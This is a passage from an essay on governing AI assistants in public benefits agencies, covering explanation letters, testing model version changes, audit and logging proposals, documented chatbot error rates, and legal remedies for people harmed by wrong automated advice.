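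Other research suggests that personalisation itself adds little to persuasiveness. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), with about 77,000 participants, found that personalisation had a much smaller effect than how developers trained and instructed the models. The most persuasive models packed their answers with factual claims and tended to be less accurate. None of these studies concerned people deciding whether to appeal against a refusal, but an agency still has good reason to worry about any explanation that sounds very convincing, whether or not it uses personal details.

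Counting complaints or appeals won't settle the matter. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly:

| | Standard letter | Personalised letter |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused people who challenge | 40 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correctly refused people who challenge | 90 of 900 | 27 of 900 |
| All challenges | 130 | 57 |
| Share of challenges that should succeed | 31% | 53% |

With the personalised letter, ten more people have lost money they were entitled to. A manager who looked only at the last two rows could miss this and conclude that the letter works very well, because fewer people appeal and those who do have better cases.

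A useful explanation should lead more claimants who were wrongly refused to challenge the decision, and fewer who were rightly refused. To test this, the agency can send different versions of the explanation to randomly chosen claimants, then have independent officials decide a random sample of the refusals again. The sample must include people who didn't appeal. The agency should also compare the results for different groups of claimants, because a friendly tone might reassure one group and put off another.

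Until it has such evidence, an agency should keep persuasion out of its notices. It can explain which fact mattered and what evidence could change the result. It shouldn't call the decision fair or predict that an appeal will fail, since the agency is the other party to the appeal.

### Two notices for one refusal

Suppose Ruth and Dean, the two carers, had each been looking after their mothers for 30 hours a week instead of 40. Each told the agency "5 hours a day, Monday to Saturday", and software refused both claims. Ruth prefers short answers, and Dean has asked for simpler letters because of his dyslexia. Ruth's notice might read:

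> We refused your claim for Carer's Allowance on 1 March 2027. On 20 February you wrote that you care for your mother "5 hours a day, Monday to Saturday", which is 5 × 6 = 30 hours a week. You must provide at least 35 hours (Social Security (Invalid Care Allowance) Regulations 1976, regulation 4). We accept that you meet the other conditions. Software made this decision. You can ask a person to look at it again for free by requesting a mandatory reconsideration online, by phone or by post by 1 April 2027. If you miss the date, you can still ask and explain why. You can also tell us if the hours are wrong or incomplete. Cooking, shopping and help with bills can count. If you still disagree after the reconsideration, you can appeal to an independent tribunal. You may be able to get Carer's Credit, which helps protect your State Pension and requires 20 hours of care a week.

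Dean's could read:

> 1 March 2027
>
> Dear Dean,
>
> You asked for Carer's Allowance. We have said no.
>
> We used what you told us on 20 February. You said that you care for your mum "5 hours a day, Monday to Saturday". That makes 30 hours a week.
>
> The law requires at least 35 hours a week, so you are 5 hours short. You meet all the other conditions.
>
> The rule is regulation 4 of the Social Security (Invalid Care Allowance) Regulations 1976.
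>
> A computer made this decision. You can ask for a person to look at it again. This is called a "mandatory reconsideration", and it is free. You need to ask by 1 April 2027, online, by phone or by post. If you miss that date, you can still ask, but please tell us why you are late.
>
> Please tell us if we got your hours wrong or if you left anything out. Cooking, shopping and help with bills can count.
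>
> If you still disagree after that, you can appeal to a tribunal, which is independent of us.
>
> You may be able to get Carer's Credit, which helps protect your State Pension. You need to give 20 hours of care a week.
>
> We can also read this letter to you or send it as audio.

Dean's letter offers audio because he has dyslexia. Both letters include everything else that could affect what either of them does next, including the kinds of care they may have forgotten to count. If Ruth's letter left those out to save space, she might accept the refusal, while Dean might remember six hours of shopping and successfully challenge his.

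## Handling changes of model and keeping records

The notices to Ruth and Dean came from the same software on the same day. If Dean had applied two months later, an updated assistant might have understood his message about his hours differently, even though the law still required 35. A paired test wouldn't reveal this difference, because it compares two people on one version of a system. An agency has to compare versions to find out whether April's claimants and May's get the same treatment, and it needs good records of the earlier version to do so.

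### Results can change while the law doesn't

An agency can alter an assistant's results by editing the prompt, adjusting the search or changing what the memory stores, but it may also have to accept changes it didn't choose. DSIT's transparency record for GOV.UK Chat names the exact version of Claude Sonnet 4 used in the autumn 2025 pilot. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company retired this version from its own platforms on 15 June 2026, with two months' notice. GOV.UK Chat gets its models through Amazon's Bedrock service, which sets its own retirement dates. According to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*, the model reached end of life there on 14 October and requests to it now fail, so the British team must have moved to another model.

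Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. For models launched before September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises at least 12 months on Bedrock. An agency that rents a model on these terms can only postpone a change of model. It could keep a model for longer by running an openly available one on its own computers, but claimants would miss out on improvements.

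The documents GOV.UK Chat searches change more often than its model. Its search index receives new text whenever a department publishes or updates a page, which keeps benefit rates current. But even if a department only rewords its page on carers' benefits, the search may rank the page lower, and some carers may no longer be told about those benefits.

If the GOV.UK Chat team changed how many old messages the model receives, returning users could get different answers while new users noticed no change. The government's help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains that the assistant uses earlier messages as context, and that clearing them before asking about something new will make answers "more accurate".

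### Testing a new version before release

The Government Digital Service (GDS) tests changes to GOV.UK Chat on questions with known good answers. It uses six criteria: whether answers follow official guidance, are relevant, are accurate, are complete, are consistent, and avoid inappropriate content. GDS aimed for each change to improve at least one of these without compromising the others. *Support GOV.UK Chat* mentions a web interface that departments use for testing, so the DWP could try its own benefits cases there.

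This is a sensible routine, but an average score can stay the same while many individual results change in both directions. An agency therefore needs to compare the versions case by case:

1. Freeze a reference set of cases, each with its facts, the claimant's messages and the answer the law requires. Keep some cases hidden from the developers so that they can't tune the assistant to them.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same cases and the same documents, several times each, to separate real changes from run-to-run variation.
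3. Have lawyers or experienced caseworkers classify every changed result without knowing which version produced it.
4. Get approval from whoever is responsible for that kind of change.
5. Record what changed, the test results, who approved the release and why.

The agency has to do this while the old model still works, because once the supplier switches it off, the agency will have nothing to compare the new model with.

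| Changed result | Example | Who approves it | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | The new version mentions a benefit that the old one wrongly left out | Head of the service | Release it, and look for people the old version misled |
| New error | The new version records a child who lives with his father half the week as no child | Nobody | Fix it, or send such cases to an official |
| Different use of a discretion | The new version recommends fewer hardship payments | Official responsible for the policy, with legal advice | Reject it, or adopt and announce it as a change of policy |
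| Presentation | Shorter sentences | Content designer | Check that every fact and warning is still there |

The reference set should deliberately include rare kinds of case. Suppose the new version makes a mistake that affects one claim in 1,000. A random set of 500 claims has about a 61% chance of containing no affected claims, so the agency would probably miss the mistake in testing. At 50,000 claims a month, it would affect about 50 people every month.

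Many technology companies release a new version to 5% of users first, to see what happens. In a benefits service, this means treating identical claimants differently at random. The agency can learn much the same by running the new version alongside the old one and sending people only the old version's results.

### When 750 results change

Suppose an agency decides 50,000 claims a month and plans to change its model on 1 May. It reruns April's claims through the new version, and 750 of the results (1.5%) change. Caseworkers find that 500 of the changes correct errors and 250 introduce new ones.

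| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both versions | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Wrong only in this version | 500 | 250 |
| Total wrong | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 96.5% |

The new version is better, and most managers would release it, but 750 of the people who claimed in April would have got a different result if they had applied in May with the same facts under the same law.

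The agency owes a corrected decision to the 500 people whose claims the old version got wrong. It now knows who they are, so it can't apply the improvement only from May. The other 250 April claimants got the right result and need nothing, but the new version will get claims like theirs wrong in May unless the agency intervenes. Since the agency found these errors before the release, it would be making wrong decisions knowingly. Each month of delay to the new version would leave about 500 people with errors that it avoids. It would be better to release it and send claims that resemble the 250 to officials until the developers have fixed the problem.

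The 1,500 people who got wrong results from both versions are easy to overlook because their results didn't change. The agency will find them only if it also checks a sample of unchanged results against the law.

The old version will have made some errors in claimants' favour, but under *Gallaher* a May claimant can't demand that the agency repeat them. Changes to discretionary payments are harder to defend. If the new model recommends hardship payments less often, the agency can't justify the difference by pointing out that its supplier retired the old model, because that has nothing to do with any claimant's hardship.

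### Caputo's Dossier and the GOV.UK Chat record

Caputo proposes three changes to American administrative law that would make much of this good practice a legal requirement. The first is a Model and System Dossier, a file an agency would have to keep whenever it relies on AI to make rules or decide cases. It would be part of the administrative record, the evidence a court examines when somebody challenges a decision. Systems that affect people more seriously would need fuller documentation.

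Britain already publishes transparency records similar to the Dossier. Computer Weekly reports that these records cover tools that interact directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions. The table compares the proposed contents of the Dossier with the GOV.UK Chat record of October 2025.

| Part of the Dossier | What it should contain | GOV.UK Chat record |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Purpose, and how far officials really use their discretion | Explains the purpose and calls the tool a source of guidance only |
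| Data | Sources, gaps and known biases | Describes the GOV.UK pages, but not the model's training data |
| Performance | Accuracy and error rates, including for different groups | Describes the methods but gives no figures |
| Stress tests | Attacks and unusual cases, and weaknesses that remain | Reports tests and admits that some attacks may succeed |
| Monitoring | How the agency will notice deterioration, and what triggers a review | Promises monitoring without giving a trigger |
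| Traceability | What the agency can reconstruct about one decision | Lists source links and 12 months of logs |
| Change log | What changed, when and why | None |
| Responsibility | Who owns the system and can authorise changes | Names the team and the senior post |
| Supplier | Audit rights, secrecy and the ability to switch | Names Anthropic and its role, but no such terms |

The record is more informative than most companies' descriptions of their chatbots, and it includes the exact model name, which few governments would publish. But it describes the assistant as "beating industry standards" for accuracy without giving a number, and the test questions aren't public. It also omits the system prompt. It lists assessments of data protection and security but none of equality, so an outsider can't tell whether the team considered how the assistant treats people who write badly.

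It also shows how quickly a record becomes outdated. It describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, but the chat is now available to all the app's users, and the model has since gone out of service. A record like this needs a new entry with every release, and the old entries should stay public so that someone who disputes an answer from last November can find out which version gave it.

### When a model change becomes a rule change

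Caputo's second proposal, the material-model-change trigger, concerns updates that alter how an agency in effect applies the law. An agency would consider four things:

- Outcomes: whether the update changes how often the system approves claims, by more than a threshold set in advance.
- Reasoning: whether different facts now drive the results, such as medical evidence instead of work history. People may then need to present their cases differently even if the approval rate is the same.
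- Populations: whether some groups do worse, even if overall accuracy improves.
- Architecture: whether the agency has replaced the kind of model, rather than retrained the existing one.

After a material change, the agency would update the Dossier, give public notice and explain the expected effect. These steps are less demanding than the full notice-and-comment process for new rules.

The outcomes test could miss the changes in the example above. If 375 of the 750 changes turned refusals into awards and the other 375 turned awards into refusals, the approval rate would stay the same. An agency should therefore base its threshold on both the share of individual results that change and the overall approval rate.

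A further legal difficulty is that the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that judges can't require notice and comment for changes to interpretive rules, because the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't. Caputo replies that a model change which alters the standard an agency actually applies amends the rule itself, so the Act's existing procedure should cover it. That is a good argument for the most serious changes, but for lesser ones the lighter duty of notice would probably have to come from Congress or the agencies themselves. The Act's exemption for benefits would also limit how much the argument helps claimants.

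In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that people judge authority by whether they can recognise its rules and challenge its decisions, not just by its accuracy. On that view, the agency in the example should tell the public about its new model even though the model makes fewer mistakes.

### Deference to audit

Under Caputo's third proposal, a court would presume that the technical part of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had kept a Dossier, tested and monitored its system, logged changes and obtained independent verification. An agency that hadn't done these things would face more sceptical review. Claimants could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias that the tests missed, but not merely by asserting that AI is unreliable.

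The argument for audits is that judges can't assess a language model themselves, and an audit measures how the system behaves instead of relying on the agency's explanation. One audit can also support thousands of decisions, whereas a court usually examines one at a time. Caputo would combine audit units inside agencies, outside bodies such as the Government Accountability Office (which audits the federal government for Congress), and a central reviewer for the systems with the greatest impact.

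Cost is the most obvious objection. Suppose an audit costs $500,000 and the agency decides 50,000 claims a month. If the audited version stays in use for a year, the audit costs 83 cents a claim. If the agency releases a new version every month and repeats the whole audit each time, it costs $10 a claim. An office with 500 claims a month would pay $83 a claim even with one audit a year. Caputo expects automation to keep costs down, but accepts that the proposal fails if the cost of audits rises in step with the complexity of the systems. Repeat audits may cost less because the agency can reuse its reference set. If a new version changed the results in 1.5% of 2,000 reference cases, lawyers would have to examine only those 30 cases and a sample of the others. Small offices could share a reference set and an auditor.

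Suppliers may refuse to disclose how their models work or what data they trained them on. Caputo proposes that the agency state what is missing and why, and that courts be able to order confidential disclosure to a challenger's experts. Secrecy hinders paired tests less, but the auditor needs access to the complete assistant, which the contract should guarantee.

The most serious worry is that audits will become a formality. An agency could hire a friendly auditor, test easy cases and then ask the court to defer. Internal auditors may share the blind spots of the teams they check, as Caputo acknowledges. Even an honest audit can check the wrong thing. Robodebt's software did its arithmetic consistently, and an audit of its calculations might well have passed it. Courts should therefore never defer to an audit on whether the rule the software applies is lawful.

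Deference also puts the burden on claimants, few of whom can afford an expert to find the flaw. *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper from the British campaign group Open Rights Group, makes a proposal that would help them: regular audits that can include commissioning expert evidence for judicial review. It also proposes that approval for systems posing a high risk to human rights should expire after a set period, and that agencies should seek fresh authorisation before using a system for a new purpose.

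A court could also defer only in the kinds of case the auditor tested. For example, an audit of 1,000 people with steady jobs gives little reason to trust a decision about somebody with irregular shifts.

### The federal rules for high-impact AI

American federal agencies already have to do some of what Caputo wants. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget director, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that this includes AI that affects people's ability to apply for critical benefits, decides their claims or looks for fraud. A system isn't excluded just because an official is involved in the process.

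Before using such a system, an agency must test it, if necessary by querying it from outside, and write an impact assessment. A reviewer who took no part in the development must comment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, collect feedback and, where appropriate, offer people a timely human review and an appeal. An agency that can't comply must stop using the system. The deadline for documenting all this was April 2026.

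Agencies also have to reassess a system after a "significant modification", one that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. This resembles Caputo's trigger, but it leads to an internal reassessment rather than a public notice. Vought's memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue an agency for skipping a step, and it doesn't bind the states.

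An agency can avoid the minimum practices in several ways. Limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, though the agency must publish a summary of each waiver. An agency can also avoid the practices by concluding that its AI isn't a principal basis for the decision. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel office told agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the stricter category. A benefits agency could try to describe its claims assistant in the same way.

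### What a court needs from the log

Suppose the jobseeker who lost five weeks' money challenges the agency eight months later. A Dossier would describe the assistant in general, but the court would need to know what it told this person and why. The log should contain:

- the complete conversation, with times, and any older messages or stored memory that the model received
- the exact model, settings and prompt
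- the passages the search found, as they were worded that day
- any records the assistant fetched, facts it passed to a rules engine, and actions it took
- drafts that a safety check blocked or changed
- if an official was involved, what appeared on the official's screen and what the official changed

The agency needs to store each version of the prompt and the guidance only once, and each conversation can refer to them by number. DSIT's record says GOV.UK Chat keeps questions, answers and details of the model's responses, which is a good start. The record doesn't mention keeping old prompts or the wording of the passages.

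No log lets the agency replay an exchange perfectly. The model may no longer be available, and a new model's answer is poor evidence of what the old one would have produced. Anthropic has promised to preserve retired models and hopes to make them available again eventually, but that won't help someone with a hearing next month. The company has also removed the "temperature" setting, which developers used to reduce randomness, from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. The agency must therefore save the original answer.

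American law on federal records covers only part of this list. Under the National Archives' August 2026 *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, using AI doesn't automatically create a record that agencies must keep. Prompts and outputs usually become records if the agency saves them and uses them for official business, and one factor is whether the agency relied on them in a decision. Notes that officials keep only for "personal convenience" don't count as records. Will (2026) reports in *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* that agencies needn't keep commercial software such as ChatGPT or Gemini if they haven't significantly modified it.

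The convenience exception carries a risk for claimants. An official might privately ask a chatbot whether a claim looks suspicious, refuse the claim, and then delete the chat, treating it as a personal note. If the chat influenced the refusal, the agency relied on it and should keep it. The National Archives guidance also allows agencies to destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next document. An agency shouldn't destroy an AI recommendation on this basis just because the official has signed the final letter, since a court may need to compare the two.

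### Logs and privacy

A log that is complete enough for a court will contain a great deal about people's health, debts and families. Users have reason to worry about who will read it. In its privacy notice, DSIT promises not to sell the data but says it will share it when the law requires, for example under a court order or to prevent fraud. People who know this may not tell the assistant facts that would have helped them.

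Deleting all conversations quickly would protect users' privacy but destroy evidence they may need to challenge a decision. Even keeping records for 12 months may not be long enough for an assistant that helps with claims, because the DWP can accept some late requests for reconsideration up to 13 months after a decision. An agency could delete general enquiries after a few weeks, once it has taken a sample for testing and removed the personal details from it. It could keep a conversation that led to a claim, a refusal or a referral until the time for challenging the result has passed. Investigators shouldn't be able to search either set of records without specific legal authority.

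When GOV.UK Chat users clear their chats, as the help page suggests, they lose access to their old questions and answers, but the government keeps its copy on its servers for up to 12 months. Users can request their data, but they have to know that it still exists. The assistant should offer to save a copy for them before it clears anything.

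## Putting errors right for everyone affected

A saved conversation lets the jobseeker prove what the assistant said, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the lost five weeks. It also doesn't help other people who got the same poor answer. An assistant will repeat a mistake until somebody notices, so an agency has to know how often its assistant is wrong and be able to find everyone who lost out.

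### How often government assistants are wrong

The Government Digital Service puts GOV.UK Chat's accuracy at 90% across all topics, up from 76% in its earliest benchmark. At the official launch in May 2026, the team reported the same performance as in the latest pilot. Experts and automated tools pass an answer only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. The 90% figure is therefore fairly strict, because an answer that deals correctly with only half of a question fails. But the assistant leaves 12% of in-scope questions unanswered. If the 90% refers to the answers it does give, about 79% of in-scope questions get an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

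Accuracy also varies by subject. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes a test by LITRG, a British group that works on tax for people with low incomes. The chatbot correctly explained when bank interest requires a tax return, but it wrongly told someone giving a house to their sister that no capital gains tax would arise. Asked whether a person with a £33,000 pension had to repay their winter fuel payment, it began with an unqualified no, although other income could take them over the £35,000 limit. LITRG found accuracy below 90% on a small sample of tax questions.

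Users can't be relied on to report such mistakes, because someone wrongly told that they owe no tax has good reason to be pleased. In the government's survey, 73% found the chat useful, a figure that seems to come from 45 responses, but users could find a wrong answer useful too.

New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in autumn 2023 to advise business owners, did much worse. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) says that reporters who tested it in 2024 found it advising that employers could take a cut of workers' tips and that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The Associated Press's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports that the mayor kept it online while admitting it was "wrong in some areas".

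The city later put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) explains how it reached that figure:

| Measure | City's method | Auditors' finding |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Over 95%, using a count of recorded prompts | 84.8% to 92.7% of questions asked, for August 2025 |
| Mediocre answers | Left those marked "Room for Improvement" out of the accuracy rate | They noted the omission but gave no separate figure |
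| Negative feedback | About 2.25% of all responses | 50 of the 70 users who gave a rating |

The city's feedback figure counts everyone who didn't press a button as satisfied. In another sample, the chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered.

The auditors also found the kind of inequality that paired tests are used to detect. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when the auditors changed the last words to "5 year old kid". They warned that such differences could particularly affect people who have learning disabilities or speak English as a second language.

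A new mayor had closed the chatbot by 4 February 2026. The closing notice directed visitors to the city's main website, which didn't help a tenant whom a landlord had already turned away. Tenants and workers could lose out because of the chatbot's advice without using it themselves, so an agency can't assume that it needs to compensate only users.

### Who bears the loss from wrong official advice

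DSIT's terms for GOV.UK Chat make users responsible for checking its answers. That is a lot to ask of people who turned to the assistant because they found the guidance hard to follow. *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024) reports that some users dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name.

American law can leave the whole loss with the person who relied on the advice. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, had a disability pension that he would lose if he earned too much. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn as a school bus driver. A specialist there described a rule that Congress had replaced in 1982 and gave him an outdated official form stating it. He worked overtime, went over the current limit and lost six months' pension, worth $3,993.

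In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), Richmond sought payment by relying on estoppel, a doctrine that can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has acted on. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to order payment, holding that courts can't use estoppel to make the federal government pay money that no statute authorises, because the Constitution leaves spending to Congress.

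The court in *Richmond* left open whether estoppel could succeed in a case that didn't involve public money, and its rule doesn't bar payments that a statute allows. If an assistant wrongly discourages an eligible person from claiming, that person can still claim later. But if the benefit runs only from the date of the claim, *Richmond* would probably prevent an American court from awarding benefits for the weeks already lost.

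In 1989, Congress provided a remedy for Social Security. If someone fails to apply because an officer or employee of the Social Security Administration misinformed them about their eligibility, the law treats them as having applied on the day they got the misinformation, or when they became eligible if that was later. The second jobseeker needs almost exactly this remedy. But an agency could argue that it doesn't cover a chatbot's advice, because a chatbot is neither an officer nor an employee. Congress could extend the remedy to chatbots with a short amendment.

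The court in *Richmond* also worried that liability would make agencies give less advice, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer. It thought it unrealistic to expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of federal employees. This reasoning is weaker for an assistant, which an agency can test before release and correct for everybody at once. But one fault can produce thousands of claims, and an agency facing unlimited liability might make its assistant refuse every difficult question. The 1989 remedy largely avoids this problem because it gives people only the benefit they would have received without the error.

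English law starts from a more generous principle, legitimate expectation. A court can hold a public body to a clear promise unless a sufficient public interest justifies breaking it. In *Coughlan* (1999), the Court of Appeal held a health authority to its promise that severely disabled residents could stay in their home for life. But 39 Essex Chambers' *Remedies where giving effect to a legitimate expectation would be ultra vires* explains that, traditionally, the body must have had the power both to make the promise and to keep it. If an assistant promises Ruth a benefit that the regulations deny her, she is in much the same position as Richmond.

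Discretionary payments are a harder case, because an assistant might promise a hardship payment that the agency could lawfully make but only an official may approve. *Stuck at a crossroad*, an article on the doctrine, describes the limit as the powers of the whole public body, not those of the individual who made the promise, which would help the claimant. Local Government Lawyer's *Promises, promises* takes the stricter view that a promise fails if the council official who made it exceeded their own authority, even if they appeared to have it. Agencies will prefer the stricter view, since they can say that nobody authorised a chatbot to promise anything. The claimant must also show that the promise was clear and unqualified, which is difficult if every answer comes with a warning.

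The second jobseeker is even worse off, because the assistant promised nothing. Universal Credit regulations allow up to a month's backdating in certain circumstances. These include a breakdown of the official computer system that stops someone claiming online, but not poor advice from a system that is working. The jobseeker could ask the department for a discretionary compensation payment, but has no right to one.

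A private company had less success in avoiding responsibility in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, and it answered that passengers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket. A page the chatbot linked to gave the real rule, which excluded applications after travel. Air Canada refused a refund and denied liability for the chatbot's information. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, and awarded C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation, plus interest and fees.

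The decision against Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, and the airline defended itself badly, failing to produce the contract terms it relied on. But it lost because it expected a customer to check its chatbot's answers against a linked page, and the British government expects benefit claimants to do the same.

### Simple guidance and people without advisers

Blank and Osofsky (2023) argue in *Automated Agencies* that automated guidance can widen inequality even when everyone gets the same answer, because some people can protect themselves from bad guidance by paying for better advice. They studied the US government's older tools, including the tax authority's Interactive Tax Assistant and an immigration assistant called Emma, and interviewed the officials responsible for them.

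Their main criticism is of what they call "simplexity". Blank and Osofsky (2025), in *Simplexity*, define this as a clear and simple explanation of the law that doesn't highlight its complexity, when nobody has actually made the law simpler. Emma, for instance, told permanent residents that brief trips abroad usually don't affect their status, without asking about their circumstances. The effect of an error then depends on whether the user has an adviser:

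| Direction of the error | With an adviser | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Against the user | The adviser finds the better legal position | The user doesn't claim, and the agency has no reason to contact them |
| In the user's favour | The adviser warns them, or writes an opinion that may protect them from penalties | The user claims, and may have to repay the money with a penalty |

The officials weren't looking for such errors. One told Blank and Osofsky that the content could never be inaccurate, because the agency had vetted it. Others thought people didn't rely on the tools, although the tools answered millions of questions. *Automating Federal Agencies*, a later summary of Blank and Osofsky's research, adds that agencies mostly judged these systems by user satisfaction surveys, and that lawyers weren't always involved in developing them.

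The obvious defence of automated guidance is that most people would otherwise get none. Blank and Osofsky cite a report that callers to the American tax authority had a one-in-nine chance of reaching anybody. They accept that the alternatives also have drawbacks, since a simpler law would target help less precisely and leaving a complex law unexplained would be undemocratic.

The overall benefit of an assistant is a good reason to offer one, but it doesn't justify leaving people harmed by its mistakes without a remedy. Suppose 300 of 1,000 eligible people would claim a benefit unaided. An assistant gives 900 of the 1,000 a good answer, and 60% of them claim. It wrongly discourages the other 100, and only ten of them claim. Total claims rise from 300 to 550, but about 30 of the discouraged group would have claimed without the assistant, so roughly 20 people are worse off because they used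 it. The agency can easily afford to compensate them, given how much the assistant has helped everyone else.

Blank and Osofsky propose that an automated statement should bind the agency if the tool gives everyone the same wording. If the answer depends on facts the user enters, the user could rely on it only as a defence against penalties, because users might enter false facts to get a favourable answer. A personalised assistant adapts nearly everything to the user, so almost none of its answers would bind the agency under this proposal. That goes too far, because the agency can see from the log what the user entered. The agency should honour the answer if those facts were true and complete and it has the legal power to do so.

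They also want users to be able to download their conversations, and agencies to date their answers and keep a public archive of changes.

### Why individual complaints aren't enough

Archives and downloads help only people who already suspect a mistake. Gules-Guctas's doctoral dissertation, *Naming And Blaming Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023), used interviews, court opinions, expert reports and depositions to trace how errors in automated benefits decisions became lawsuits. Claimants got no proper explanation, didn't understand how the system worked, and found it futile to question the system at hearings. They tended to recognise a decision as wrong because it contradicted their past experience. To get a remedy, they then had to persist without knowing the cause of the problem and have a due process claim available.

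Past experience protects some claimants more than others. Bradley Ledgerwood in Arkansas could see that the state had cut his care hours, but a first-time claimant has no earlier award to compare with.

Differences in who notices an error and who pursues a complaint can compound. Suppose 5,000 people with advisers and 5,000 without lose money because of a fault. Among those with advisers, 40% notice, and half of those pursue a complaint to the end. Among those without, 10% notice, and a fifth of those pursue a complaint to the end. If all these complaints succeed and the agency repays only the people who complained, it will repay 1,000 people with advisers and 100 without.

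Complaints still help agencies find faults. Gules-Guctas found that court cases revealed kinds of error that formal, top-down audits miss. An agency should therefore treat one well-founded complaint as evidence about everyone in the same position, not as a private dispute to settle with the complainant.

### Correcting an error at scale

Once an agency has confirmed a fault, it can correct it in six steps:

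1. **Define the fault.** State what went wrong, in which versions and between which dates. "Poor advice on Universal Credit" is too vague to search for. "Didn't mention Universal Credit to users who said that their work had stopped" is specific enough.
2. **Find every case.** Search the logs for affected conversations, including those that ended without a claim.
3. **Reopen the cases.** Don't wait for complaints, and don't ask people for screenshots of conversations that the agency already holds.
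4. **Suspend recovery.** Stop collecting debts and penalties that may result from the fault until someone has checked them.
5. **Tell people.** Send each person the facts, the mistake, the correction and a way to dispute it.
6. **Publish the count.** Report how many people the fault affected, how many the agency reached and repaid, and how many it couldn't trace.

The first step also has to stop the harm. The Government Digital Service avoids fixes aimed at particular questions, because every improvement to GOV.UK Chat has to work across all its guidance. That is sensible, but a general fix takes time. Until it is ready, the assistant could reply to the affected questions with a link to the guidance and a way to contact an official.

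The search in step 2 can reproduce the original inequality. A keyword search for "unemployed" will miss people who wrote that their boss had let them go, and it will miss a larger share of people who spell badly. A language model can search by meaning, but the agency still has to check which conversations it missed. Suppose there are 200,000 conversations. The search flags 3,000, and staff confirm that the fault affected 2,400 of them. They read a random 2,000 of the remaining 197,000 and find six more. This suggests that the search missed about 590 affected conversations, although the true number could plausibly be from 200 to 1,300. The agency should widen the search before it announces that it has found everyone.

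The agency must also be able to contact the people it finds. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat privacy notice*, a code linked to the user's sign-in groups their conversations, which ought to help with tracing. But LITRG notes that users can open an account with just an email address, so the agency may not be able to match a conversation to a benefit claim. It could email these users and invite them to come forward. If the logs are kept for only 12 months, the agency will not be able to trace individuals affected by an older fault and will need a public notice and a simple claim form.

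When it reopens a case, the agency has to decide what the person would have done if they had received the right answer. Few people can prove that they would have claimed a benefit they had never heard of. The fairest approach is to presume that an eligible person would have claimed promptly, unless the record suggests otherwise. The agency will overpay a few people this way, but demanding proof would exclude many more who deserve the money.

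Step 4 matters because some faults lead to overpayments. British law allows the DWP to recover overpayments of Universal Credit even when the department caused them, but the department can choose not to. A claimant who reported everything honestly and followed the assistant's advice has a strong case for keeping the money, and certainly shouldn't pay a penalty.

The National Health Law Program's *Fairness in Automated Decision-Making Systems* sets a good standard for step 5. People should be able to identify that an automated system was used, what its error was, and how to put it right. A letter to the second jobseeker might read:

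> On 3 February 2027 you told our online assistant that your work had stopped and you were short of money. It gave you tips on finding work. It should also have told you about Universal Credit, and that payment normally starts from the day you claim. You claimed on 10 March, 35 days later. We have worked out that you would have received £520 for those 35 days. We will pay you this as compensation by 30 June. You do not need to do anything. We have enclosed the conversation and our calculation. If any of this is wrong, or the delay cost you more, for example in late rent charges, you can tell us online, by phone or by post. Someone who did not work on the assistant will look at what you tell us.

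The last sentence but one is there because a late payment can cost someone much more than the payment itself.

### Who should lead the correction

The agency is usually in the best position to correct an error, because it has the logs, the payment records and people's addresses. In 2021 the DWP began searching its own records for pensioners, mostly women, whose State Pension it had underpaid. That year the National Audit Office reported the department's estimate that it owed 134,000 people more than £1 billion. Few of these pensioners could have worked out their own entitlement, so a system that relied on complaints would have missed most of them. But an agency also has a financial interest in defining the fault narrowly, and it can hardly be trusted to reassess cases decided under a rule it still believes is lawful.

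A class action can force an unwilling agency to disclose documents and repay everyone affected, as happened with Robodebt and MiDAS. It works best when software applied one unlawful rule to everyone. Advice from a language model is harder to litigate this way because the wording differs for each person, and the agency will argue that each person relied on it differently. Claimants could respond with a paired test showing a common pattern, although few lawyers have tried this yet. Class actions are also slow, and legal costs are deducted from many settlements.

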